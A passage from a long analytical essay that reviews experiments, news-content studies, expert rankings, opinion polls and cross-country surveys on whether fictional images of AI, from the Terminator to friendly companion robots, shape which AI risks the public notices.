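Carpenter also tested the opposite worry, that a comic-book name makes people laugh at a serious subject, and found no sign of that either. The name could have alarmed some people and amused others, but the two effects would have had to be about the same size to cancel out.

Kevin Young and Carpenter followed this up in a 2018 article, which they summarise on Good Authority, a website about political science. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which hit films and series they had seen from a list that included several featuring killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. Neither this reminder nor calling the weapons "killer robots" changed opinion overall.

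People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and the prime strengthened their opposition. But this applied only to the most devoted viewers, who are a small part of the American public.

The link between viewing and opposition is a correlation, because people chose for themselves how much science fiction to watch. Those who already distrust machines may enjoy films about dangerous ones. The effect of the prime on devoted viewers is better evidence of influence, since Young and Carpenter decided at random who would receive it. It suggests that people who know many of these films become more hostile to autonomous weapons when they think about the films. However, an effect found only in a small subgroup is more likely to be due to chance than one found in the whole sample.

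When Americans explained their views on killer robots in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that opposition was most concentrated among the highly educated, the well-informed and the military. Soldiers presumably have better sources of information about weapons than films. People do not always know what has influenced them, but these answers fit the view that films give people a way to talk about fears they have for other reasons.

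Because both surveys named the danger, they cannot show whether films make autonomous weapons come to mind before biased software does.

### People who watch a lot of science fiction

Paul Brewer and colleagues found in 2022 that people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI. Cultivation theory would predict the reverse, because heavy viewers would see more films about hostile machines and learn to fear and oppose AI. Nader and colleagues have also linked viewing habits to attitudes towards AI.

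Brewer's result does not contradict Young and Carpenter's, because a person can support AI in hospitals and oppose it in missiles. Brewer's result is also a correlation, and may well arise because people who like new technology tend both to watch science fiction and to support AI. In other surveys, science fiction viewers were also more favourable to gene editing and therapeutic cloning. Brewer and colleagues also found more support for AI among people who followed science and technology news.

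Frightening films may instead make people want a technology. David Kirby, who studies science in the cinema, argues that even a menacing story can do this by showing audiences what an invention might do. His examples include *The Lawnmower Man*, a 1992 horror film that generated enthusiasm for virtual reality. If Kirby is right, critics cannot tell from a film's plot whether it will make audiences fear a technology or want it.

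### Pictures next to the text

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested the kind of picture that newspapers put beside articles on AI. In March 2020, the researchers randomly divided 1,936 American adults into four groups. The first saw a Terminator, Ultron (a robot villain from a superhero film) and the Skynet logo. The second saw an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri assistant, the third saw two friendly-looking household robots, and the fourth saw no picture.

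Bingaman and colleagues also varied the text. Some people read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Others read that it would disrupt lives and could end humanity. Others read both claims, and the rest read neither. Everyone then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI.

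The pictures had no clear effect by themselves. They accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in support, and differences that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The text had slightly more effect. People who read only the hopeful claim scored 2.59 on average, those who read only the alarming one scored 2.41, and those who read no claim scored 2.50. Neither of the first two groups differed significantly from the group that read no claim.

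Pictures seemed to matter more when they matched the text. Average support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the everyday assistants with the hopeful claim, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the film villains with the alarming one. That difference of 0.48 overstates the effect of the pictures, partly because the text differed too. It is also the gap between the highest and lowest averages from 16 combinations of text and picture, each seen by about 120 people. The highest and lowest would typically be about 0.3 apart even if neither text nor pictures had any effect.

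On this evidence, a picture of a robot beside an article on insurance probably has little effect on whether readers support AI. A picture of the Terminator beside an article on extinction, a common pairing in newspapers, might have some effect. But one glance at a picture is a weak test, and all the participants had also read a definition of AI that mentioned computers "being able to think for themselves", which may already have made some of them think of Skynet. The questions were also about support for AI in general, so a picture could have changed which danger participants had in mind without changing their answers.

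A few sentences can change what people think AI is. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes an American test of several short definitions. The best two helped people understand that AI detects patterns in data and made them focus less on AI as sentient or conscious. Across the test, 21% of participants said their understanding of AI had changed. If so little text can weaken the idea of a conscious machine, that idea may be less firmly fixed than critics of Terminator imagery fear. It would be useful to know whether people who stopped thinking of AI as conscious also started to mention different risks.

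### Dystopian novels and political violence

Researchers have tested how fiction affects political views more thoroughly than how it affects views about AI. In three experiments reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) randomly assigned participants to groups, some of which read a passage from a dystopian novel and watched scenes from the film version. The novel was usually *The Hunger Games*, in which a tyrannical government makes teenagers fight to the death on television. The participants were 272 adults recruited online and, according to Good Authority, more than 700 people of college age.

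Everyone then rated, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), how justifiable various actions would be against a government that people saw as unjust. The table combines the three experiments and compares the *Hunger Games* groups with people who had read and watched nothing.

| Action | *The Hunger Games* | Nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 73 | 74 |
| Damaging property | 34 | 28 |
| Cyber-attacks | 34 | 30 |
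| Violent protest | 27 | 21 |
| Armed rebellion | 27 | 20 |

All the differences except that for civil disobedience were statistically significant. Jones and Paris used one-tailed tests, which make significance easier to reach because they test only for a change in the predicted direction. The result for armed rebellion would still be significant under a stricter test, but the result for cyber-attacks might not be. Most participants still thought violence was rarely justified.

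In the third experiment, another group read and watched a factual account of protests in Thailand. The *Hunger Games* group rated violent protest 7 points higher than this group did, which suggests that fiction can have an effect that a factual account of a similar theme does not. But the difference between the *Hunger Games* group and the group that saw nothing was only 5 points and could have been due to chance.

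Jones and Paris found that average trust in politicians was 39 out of 100 after *The Hunger Games* and 37 without it, again a difference that could easily be chance. So a story about a murderous government changed which remedies people would accept without changing their trust in their own politicians. If films about AI work in the same way, *The Terminator* could make people more willing to accept drastic measures, such as a ban on military robots, without making them think an uprising is more likely. A survey that measured only how likely people thought an uprising was would then show no effect.

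All these effects appeared shortly after people read a passage and watched some clips. The psychologist Loris Vezzali and his colleagues tested a longer exposure, described in PsyPost's *Reading The Hunger Games can reduce prejudice and promote collective action* (2020). They randomly divided 89 Italian secondary school pupils into two groups, one of which read the Hunger Games books during the school year and met to discuss important passages. Those pupils tended to become angrier about social inequality, and more willing to act against it, than the other group. It is hard to know how much the books contributed, because discussing injustice with classmates might itself make pupils angrier about it.

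### A film about a friendly robot

Studies of hostile machines are much easier to find than studies of friendly ones. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, tested a friendly one by randomly assigning 56 students to watch one of two whole films, both from 2012. *Robot and Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia who makes friends with the robot that looks after him, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* is a comedy about time travel with no robots in it. The students answered questions immediately after the film and again about two weeks later.

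Students who had watched *Robot and Frank* said they had a clearer idea of what human-like robots could do for elderly people, scoring one point higher on a five-point scale. The difference had barely shrunk two weeks later. This large effect is unsurprising, since they had just watched such a robot at work for an hour and a half.

They were hardly more willing to use one. Their score was 0.16 points higher just after the film and 0.12 points higher two weeks later, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. With so few students, the first difference is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of about 0.65.

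Appel and colleagues nevertheless argue that the film increased acceptance indirectly. Students with a clearer idea of robots were more likely to feel that robots fitted their principles, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. But the researchers assigned only the films at random, so the answers may be linked simply because students who already liked robots gave high scores on all three questions. If the film did make some students more accepting, it must have made others less so, and Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a technology better can also make people dislike it.

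This experiment gives little support to critics of the companion image, because it included no questions about dependence. The film might even have drawn attention to that risk, since it shows a confused old man becoming attached to a machine.

### Imagining a future and expecting it

All these experiments measured opinions, but a film might also influence which futures people can picture. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of whom studied science or technology. They asked each student to imagine a very negative and a very positive future with AI and robots, however unlikely. In another part of the interview, they asked what the student thought would actually happen.

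Films dominated the answers about bad futures. Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without being asked about it, though only 15 said they liked the genre. About a third of the students used a title instead of a description, such as "Like the Matrix!" One said *The Terminator* had influenced him even though he had never seen it. Eight students denied that science fiction had influenced them, but seven of them had brought it up themselves.

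The students found good futures harder to describe. Most talked briefly about better health care or convenience, such as robots that cook and houses controlled by voice. One pictured an "almost idyllic coexistence" in which robots serve people, which is close to the companion image. Few could name a film to help them, and one explained that a world where everybody is happy offers less drama. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap", and worry that people who cannot picture a good future with AI will not be able to demand one.

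Yet being able to picture a disaster did not make the students expect one. Most thought that the films contained some truth but exaggerated it enormously, and that anything so extreme was a century or two away. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, while six considered it entirely unrealistic. A few reacted against the gloom and became more optimistic about AI than they might otherwise have been.

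A film could influence which dangers people think of first without changing how likely they consider them or how much they support AI. That would support the claim that imaginaries filter risks, and neither Young and Carpenter nor Bingaman and colleagues would have detected it. But the effect might not matter much. A student who can describe a machine uprising in detail, and thinks it might happen in 150 years, has little reason to vote differently because of it. Psychological distance could weaken her motivation further.

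The gap that Vicsek and Pinter found is also between bad futures and good ones, whereas the dispute about filtering is mostly about which bad ones people notice. They do say that the students paid more attention to dramatic, remote dangers than to bias, job losses and misinformation, especially in the earlier interviews. But the interviewers encouraged this by asking about the next 50 to 100 years and about a very negative future. Hardly anyone would answer such a question by describing a wrongly refused loan. If the interviewers had asked what AI might get wrong next year, the same students might never have mentioned *The Matrix*.

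People can mention a film without having been influenced by it. Hughes and Kitzinger's 2008 study of British focus groups on new technologies found that people used fiction mainly to illustrate a point and seldom as a source of facts. Some of the Budapest students also used films as illustrations, and not only of killer machines. One used WALL-E, a cartoon about humans who have let machines take over all their work, to express a fear of dependence. She worried that AI would do everything and leave people feeling useless, "sitting at home all day like in WALL-E".

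Vicsek and Pinter interviewed half the students in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the other half in 2024 and 2025. Science fiction was often the first group's main source of ideas about AI. The second group drew more on their own use of tools such as ChatGPT, and paid more attention to misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some students thought that using a chatbot showed how much the films had exaggerated, while others wondered what would come next if a chatbot could already talk so fluently.

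The two groups were different people, and newspapers wrote a great deal about AI between the two sets of interviews, so the interviews cannot show that using chatbots caused the change. But they are evidence against the strongest version of the complaint about films, because *The Terminator* was as famous in 2025 as in 2021, and the second group still talked about everyday harms.

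## Which AI risks the news covers and which the public names

Most people see the news far more often than films about robots, so news coverage is an obvious place to look for a filter on which AI risks get noticed. If the menace imaginary controlled what journalists wrote, much of the coverage of AI risks would be about machines turning on people. If that coverage then controlled what readers thought about, they would name that danger first when asked what worries them about AI.

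### Twelve thousand articles

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, counted the harms mentioned in online news from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to pick out 12,385 articles that described harm from AI and to summarise each harm, which produced 36,793 summaries, about three per article. The model then assigned each summary to one of seven domains from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges dozens of earlier lists of AI risks. An article could count towards several domains, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

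The table gives the American figures where Allaham and colleagues report them. The descriptions follow the definitions in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

| Domain | What it includes | Share of American articles |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Job loss, inequality, power concentration, the AI race, weak regulation, energy use | 37.3% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation campaigns, surveillance, cyberattacks, weapons, scams | 31.1% |
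| Discrimination and toxicity | Biased decisions, hate speech and other harmful content | 20.2% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI with goals of its own, dangerous capabilities, unreliable or unexplained systems | 20.0% |
| Misinformation | False statements by AI, loss of a shared reality | 19.5% |
| Privacy and security | Leaked personal data, attacks on AI systems | Second lowest in the whole sample |
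| Human-computer interaction | Over-reliance, loss of human agency | Lowest in the whole sample (9.3%) |

Almost two-thirds of the articles came from American outlets, so any overall ranking mostly reflects American coverage. Socioeconomic harm also ranked first in South Africa, where it appeared in 44.6% of articles, but misuse ranked first in the other four countries.

These figures suggest that journalists aren't preoccupied with killer robots. Even if every American article in the safety domain were about a machine uprising, far more articles would still have mentioned job loss, inequality and other socioeconomic harms. Allaham and colleagues also cite a 2022 study of German coverage whose title summarizes its finding, *Everything, but hardly any science fiction*.

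Studies of tone give critics of the menace imaginary more support. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Sanguinetti and Palomo of newspaper headlines before and after the release of ChatGPT. The study found that headlines became more negative and that newspapers often portrayed AI as an autonomous, opaque entity beyond human control. These findings on tone are compatible with the counts of topics, because a headline such as "AI is coming for your job" is about employment but also makes software sound like an invader.

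### What the categories hide

The 20% figure for the safety domain does not measure how often journalists tell stories about hostile machines, and the actual share could be lower or higher. The domain covers a delivery robot that stops working in the rain as well as a superintelligence that wipes out humanity. Some stories that resemble *The Terminator* are counted in other domains. Autonomous weapons come under misuse, and a gradual handover of decisions to machines comes under human-computer interaction.

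Critics of progress stories face a similar problem, because power concentration and job loss both count as socioeconomic harm. That category could top the American ranking even if no journalist had asked who owns the most powerful systems.

The result for dependence is easier to interpret, because over-reliance and loss of human agency have their own domain, human-computer interaction. Its 9.3% share is what critics of the companion image would expect. The domain covers only two of the repository's 24 risks, but that doesn't fully explain the low figure, since misinformation also covers two and appeared in about twice as many articles. However, GPT-4o was least accurate on this domain when Allaham and colleagues checked it against 300 summaries they had sorted by hand. It scored 0.76, compared with 1.00 on the safety domain, where a score of 1 means the model found every case and made no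 false matches.

Counting topics can also make very different articles look alike. Allaham and colleagues divided the American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9% of those from left-wing outlets. The right-wing outlets often complained about bias against conservatives, or about Google's Gemini depicting the founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on a woman, eight months pregnant, whom police arrested because facial recognition had wrongly identified her as a carjacker.

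The outlets also differed in what they meant by unsafe AI. Those on the left wrote about chatbots with crude guardrails that users could easily break, while those on the right wrote about AI annihilating humankind. Allaham and colleagues give examples of this contrast but don't count how many articles fit it. Only about 460 articles came from outlets on the right, so it would be rash to conclude that conservative readers generally picture AI as the Terminator.

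Earlier research on politics and AI coverage is mixed. A 2018 British study found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and national security, while left-leaning outlets stressed discrimination and privacy. A later study of British headlines about ChatGPT and AI found no strong polarisation.

The sample has gaps as well. Allaham and colleagues started with 921,057 links and kept the 178,172 that led to sites on a curated list of news outlets. They could retrieve only 17.5% of those articles, because the rest had disappeared or were behind pay or sign-up walls. A newspaper that charges its readers may cover AI differently from one that relies on clicks for revenue. All the articles were in English, and each counted equally, whether it led the front page or appeared at the bottom of a technology section.

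The biggest limitation for testing the distraction hypothesis is that Allaham and colleagues report one figure for the whole period, so a reader can't tell whether discrimination's share of coverage fell when the extinction warnings appeared in the spring of 2023. The period also ended before newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots in 2025 and on AI agents breaking into real companies in 2026. Those stories may have increased coverage of dependence and loss of control.

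### A benchmark from 272 experts

Expert judgement is one standard for deciding whether a risk gets too little coverage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most convenient source because it uses the same MIT catalogue. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The 272 participants from 37 countries answered in three rounds between September and November 2025.

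For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Suppose an expert gives 10% each to negligible and minor harm, 30% each to substantial and severe harm, and 20% to catastrophe. Her expected severity is:

0.10 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.4

If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts expected the worst harm from these five risks:

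| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (the AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

By the experts' ranking, journalists were not neglecting dependence, since over-reliance came only 20th out of 24. There is also little sign that they gave too much space to the dangers of powerful AI. Dangerous capabilities topped the experts' list but belong to a domain that appeared in only a fifth of American articles. This counts against the claim that the Terminator draws attention away from everyday harms, though the comparison is rough because the domains are broad.

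The ranking is open to dispute because each step on the severity scale counts as one point, even though substantial harm included fewer than 100 deaths and severe harm up to a million. A ranking by expected deaths would give much more weight to the chance of catastrophe. Governance failure had about a 14% chance of catastrophe, higher than false information, but it didn't make the top five by average severity. The order within the top five means little because the averages differ by only 0.05.

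"Catastrophe" also has a broad definition here, covering more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or the collapse of democracy or privacy. An expert who gave environmental harm a high chance of catastrophe may have been thinking of financial losses.

Saeri and colleagues admit that people may find it easier to picture security disasters than gradual social changes reaching the higher levels. That would favour weapons over dependence, for much the same reason a vivid film might. If so, the benchmark could contain some of the bias it is supposed to detect.

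The experts ranked over-reliance higher when asked to choose the three risks that concerned them most than when asked to rate severity, placing it eighth. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may have missed something the experts cared about, or that risks outside a person's own field come to mind for other reasons. Also, all the experts chose three concerns, but only those who claimed knowledge of a risk rated its severity, which left between 34 and 163 experts per risk.

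A panel of more optimistic experts would probably have rated most of the risks as less severe, but it might have ranked them in much the same order. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and they had no record of accurate forecasts. Brauner and colleagues asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public about 71 things AI might do, such as creating many jobs or regarding humans as a threat. The academics saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public. In a 2024 Pew survey that The Next Web (2026) cites, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

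The way researchers collect expert opinion can also change how risks rank. Allaham and colleagues note that academic documents in the MIT catalogue mentioned misinformation less often than any other domain, although 46% did mention it. But the Delphi panel ranked false information fifth out of 24.

### Polls that name the risk

The newest American polls show that people worry about AI's effect on work. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among people under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. Of all adults, 52% felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

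People are less pessimistic about their own households. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports an Ipsos poll from the same month, in which 53% feared that they or someone they lived with could lose a job to AI, while 37% did not worry about this at all. The 71% and 53% figures are compatible, since a nurse, for example, might expect AI to eliminate many office jobs by 2046 and still feel that her own job is quite safe.

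But none of these figures measures salience, because the pollsters brought up jobs themselves.

### Answers in people's own words

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) comes closer to measuring salience. In June 2025 Pew asked 5,023 adults to rate the risks of AI for society, and 57% rated them high or very high. It then asked those people for their main reason, in their own words, and sorted the answers into categories.

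The most common reason, given by 27% of the people who saw high risks from AI, was that it erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy or less able to think for themselves. Another 18% mentioned the effect on accurate information, 17% people's ability to control AI, and 11% crime and other malicious uses. Because only people who saw high risks answered, the 27% is about 15% of all American adults.

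Job loss is not among the four reasons Pew discusses, but New Space Economy (2025), a website that summarised the findings, gives a figure of 9% for it.

A few months later, in November and December 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for the AI company Anthropic, The Decoder reports. The percentages Coinlive gives for the three leading fears add up to 172%, so people could evidently choose more than one, and figures that high suggest they were choosing from a list.

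| Risk | Pew: reason given in people's own words | YouGov for Anthropic: cited as a fear |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker human abilities | 27% | 56% |
| False information | 18% | 52% |
| Job loss | 9% | 64% |

Job loss went from last of the three to first. This change in order is more informative than the percentages, which are not comparable because Pew asked only for a main reason, and only from people who saw high risks. Public opinion probably did not change that much in five months. Americans seem to readily recognise job loss as a worry but don't always think of it first. *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* (Davis, 2025) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025, two months after Pew's, that asked 4,446 people about a series of named concerns. More than 70% were worried about AI replacing jobs.

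Even so, the answers to an open question can depend on how it is worded, and the results on how the answers are grouped. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* reports a poll that asked people how they expected AI to change things over the next five years. About one in five of those who answered raised job loss and economic displacement, the most common answer by a wide margin. People asked about change over five years may think about their careers, while people asked Pew's question about risks for society may think about what is happening to people in general. Change Research also put fears that wealth would go to the owners of AI in the same category as lost jobs, which made the category larger.

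Other questions in Pew's survey may have influenced its result. The survey also asked whether AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, forming relationships, making difficult decisions and solving problems. If those questions came before the open-ended one, they could have prompted the most common answer.

Discrimination is the best candidate for a risk that people care about but don't think of. It is not one of the four reasons Pew discusses, yet 81% of Americans told Verasight in May 2026 that they were at least somewhat concerned about AI bias. A filter on which risks people notice would produce a gap like this, but so would the simpler fact that many people have never knowingly had a biased decision made about them.

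There is little reason to blame the Terminator for the gap, since most people who saw high risks did not mention control at all, and those who did were not necessarily thinking of a hostile machine. The man Pew quotes on control wrote that society would be too slow to regulate AI. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why extinction might not come up more often: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot connect the end of humanity with their own lives.

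### From coverage to concern

News coverage and public opinion about AI could match because coverage shapes opinion, because journalists write what their readers already think, or because both groups are reacting to the same products. Researchers often give the first explanation. *AI as We Describe It* (2025), a study of how people discuss language models in health care, cites evidence that public attitudes to new technologies can "mirror the news media's stance". *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a Swedish study, describes research by Nguyen which found that media attention to AI in different areas of society was directly related to how far AI had spread there. If so, coverage of AI in offices and worry about office jobs could rise together because more offices were using AI.

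Tracking coverage and opinion over time would help separate these explanations. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, says longitudinal studies confirm that changes in tone influence public sentiment. It also cites work in which following AI news was associated with both more trust and more fear. But these findings concern feelings about AI as a whole. They don't show whether more stories about a particular risk, such as discrimination, lead more people to name that risk some months later, as agenda-setting theory predicts.

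Comparing the news study with the Pew survey gives a crude version of that test, because the last articles date from October 2024 and Americans answered Pew's question eight months later. The result is close to the opposite of the prediction. Journalists covered over-reliance and loss of agency least, but the erosion of human abilities was the reason people gave most often. American news outlets covered socioeconomic harm most, but job loss, its most familiar example, was well down the list of survey answers.

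This is one comparison between categories that don't match exactly. Some of Pew's respondents may have meant that AI devalues human creativity, which the MIT catalogue counts as a socioeconomic harm. Coverage may also have changed between October and June. A proper test would sort the news and the answers into the same narrow categories every month for several years. It would also record incidents and the spread of AI, since either could influence both the coverage and the answers.

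Still, the mismatch is large enough to suggest that many Americans got this worry from somewhere other than the news. One of Pew's respondents, a teacher, thought AI was slowly taking over the curiosity, creativity and critical thinking that children need to develop for themselves. She could have seen this in her pupils' homework rather than read about it in a newspaper.

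## Whether countries with different AI stories worry about different risks

Most Americans have grown up around the same films, so the effect of those films is hard to detect in surveys of Americans but might show up in comparisons between countries. If popular images of AI affect which risks people notice, people raised on stories about friendly robots should think of different dangers from people raised on stories about hostile ones. Researchers call this kind of comparison a natural experiment because the groups already grew up with different stories, roughly as if an experimenter had assigned them.

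Comparisons usually pair Japan with the United States. Japan has Astro Boy, a heroic robot child from a 1950s comic, and the robot cat Doraemon, while America has *The Terminator*. If the filtering claim is right, Japanese people should be slower than Americans to mention machines turning on humans. They should also be slower to mention dependence if critics of the companion image are right. Finding that the Japanese worry less about AI in general would not be enough, since a country could be half as worried about every risk and still rank the risks in the same order.

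Many countries do not fit the contrast between friendly and hostile robots. Cave and Dihal's *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection of essays on how people around the world picture intelligent machines, has chapters on the fiction of the Indian film director Satyajit Ray, on engineering "robots with heart" in Japan and on the "algorithmic colonization" of Africa. The book came out of a research project that ran from 2018 to 2022. The project studied how different cultures see the risks and benefits of AI and what influences those views, according to CFI's *New book*, an announcement by the Cambridge research centre that Cave directs. Essays can show which stories people in a country tell, but not how many of them have those stories in mind when they think about AI. People also know stories from other countries. Japanese cinemas showed *The Terminator*, and Americans are fond of C-3PO.

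### Robots in Japan

MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, compared academic staff at a Japanese and an American university. They asked for opinions about robots and also used implicit measures, which typically infer attitudes from how quickly people sort words and pictures. Someone who groups weapons with robots faster than with people presumably associates robots with weapons, whatever she says in a questionnaire.

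The Japanese staff reported far more experience with robots than the Americans did. Yet on the implicit measures, both groups had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots, and both associated weapons more strongly with robots than with humans. When asked directly, the Americans said that people were more threatening than robots, which would be surprising if films like The Terminator had taught Americans to fear robots.

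Astro Boy had evidently not stopped the Japanese staff from associating robots with weapons. That association might come from *The Terminator*, which people in both countries know, or from news about military drones. University staff are an unusual group, but some earlier samples were less representative. Previous studies tended to recruit people at robot exhibitions, according to *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of Attitudes Toward Robots* (2008), a thesis on the same subject, and those visitors probably like robots in any country.

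### Friendly chatbots

Research on chatbots has found a clearer difference. Folk, Wu and Heine (2025), in *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots*, asked 675 university students about an imaginary conversation with a chatbot. Compared with talking to a person, students with an East Asian background expected to enjoy it more than students with a European background did. They were also less uncomfortable with other people forming social connections with chatbots. Across two studies with 1,659 people in total, differences in anthropomorphism helped explain the gap.

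This is roughly what we would expect if the popular image of AI as a companion shaped people's attitudes, but people can be comfortable with chatbots and still notice their dangers. PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* notes that the students responded to hypothetical situations and might behave differently with real chatbots. Familiarity with chatbots in East Asia may also have contributed to the difference, though it did not fully explain it.

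*Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024) compared views of chatbots and similar systems in the United States and China. Americans saw these systems as warmer and more competent than Chinese people did, but expressed less positive emotions about them. If picturing AI as a friend made people feel better about it, Americans should have had the more positive emotions.

The researchers suggest that many East Asian traditions allow that a machine can have a soul, while Western ones treat humans as unique, so human-like machines disturb Westerners more. They did not test this, and the same traditions could also support the opposite prediction, since a machine with a soul could presumably be wicked.

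### Japan and the United States in figures

Unlike these studies, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) compared the kinds of risk that people worry about. Respondents in 47 countries said how concerned they were about 13 possible harms. The table compares Japan with the United States. A rank of 1st means the most optimistic or most concerned country.

| | Japan | United States |
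|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI systems | 28% | 41% |
| Think the benefits of AI outweigh the risks | 41% | 35% |
| Rank for optimism about AI | 43rd | 40th |
| Rank for concern about cybersecurity | 43rd | 35th |
| Greatest concern | Cybersecurity or loss of human connection | Cybersecurity or loss of human connection |
| Least concern | Bias or environmental damage | Bias or environmental damage |

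There is little sign that Doraemon has made the Japanese fond of AI. 70% of them felt worried about it and only 37% felt excited. They trusted AI less than Americans did, although more of them thought its benefits outweighed its risks. The two countries differ in several ways, but not much in which risks they rank first and last.

Either bias or environmental damage ranked last among the risks in all 47 countries, and either cybersecurity or the loss of human connection ranked first in all but five. In China, Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, job loss ranked first or tied for first. Those countries share no robot stories that would explain this, but all five are emerging economies. In emerging economies, 46% of people said they had experienced or observed job loss due to AI, compared with 34% in advanced ones.

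Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* describes the 13 risks in its survey as "areas of universal concern". That is true only of the risks the pollsters listed, and asking people about a list cannot show which risks they would think of unprompted. The list also left out loss of control over AI and human extinction, the dangers that *The Terminator* should make most vivid.

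The figures are evidence against a simple contrast between East and West. In China, 68% of people were willing to trust AI, 40 percentage points more than in Japan, while Japan and the United States differed by 13 points. In South Korea, 75% felt excited about AI, twice the share in Japan.

Attitudes also changed faster than national traditions do, so stories such as Doraemon can't explain much of the change. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of Japanese people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 43% to 21%, while excitement about AI in South Korea rose by 18 points.

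### Dangers that people bring up themselves

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, comes closer to measuring which risks come to mind. In December 2025, the company's chatbot Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users in 159 countries. It asked whether AI could develop in any way that went against their hopes or values, and left them to come up with the dangers themselves. Claude then sorted the answers into categories, and an answer could go in more than one.

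Unreliable answers, jobs and the loss of human autonomy were the leading concerns in virtually every region. Further down the list, East Asia stood out:

| Concern | East Asia | All interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of skills and independent thinking | 18% | 16% |
| Loss of meaning and creativity | 13% | 12% |
| Poor governance of AI | 12% | 15% |
| Surveillance and loss of privacy | 7% | 13% |

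In North America, 18% of interviewees mentioned governance, and in Western Europe, 17% mentioned surveillance. Anthropic concludes that the West worries about who owns and controls AI, while East Asia worries more about how using it affects people. The share of interviewees who were not positive about AI overall was the same in East Asia and North America, at 34.5%.

This is the best evidence so far that people in different regions notice different risks, but it doesn't fit the complaint about the companion image. If friendly robots hid the risk of dependence, East Asians should have mentioned the loss of their own abilities less often than other people did, but they mentioned it slightly more often. A defender of the filtering claim could plausibly reply that people who picture AI as a companion think about what a companion might do to them, and that people who picture it as a ruler think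 about who controls it. But if a friendly image can either hide dependence or draw attention to it, no survey could count against the claim. Its defenders would have to decide before the next survey which effect they expect.

The interviews also have practical weaknesses. The participants were Claude users, who like AI enough to use it, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears. They spoke 70 languages, so some of the regional differences could come from how Claude classified the answers. If it missed more worries about privacy in Korean than in English, Koreans would seem less concerned about surveillance than they are.

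Results for job loss show how much the method matters. Job loss was a leading concern in Nigeria and South Africa when the University of Melbourne and KPMG gave people a list. When Anthropic asked without a list, only 18% of interviewees in Sub-Saharan Africa mentioned jobs or the economy, compared with 25% in North America. Both results can be true, as with the American polls on job loss, and the two projects also interviewed different kinds of people. But a researcher who had read only one of the reports could easily have based a theory of African attitudes on it.

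### Money, government and the middle of the scale

Countries with different stories about AI also differ in wealth. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. One suggested reason is that AI can fill gaps in services such as health care. A woman who lives a day's journey from the nearest doctor has more to gain from software that can diagnose her illness, whatever stories about AI she grew up with.

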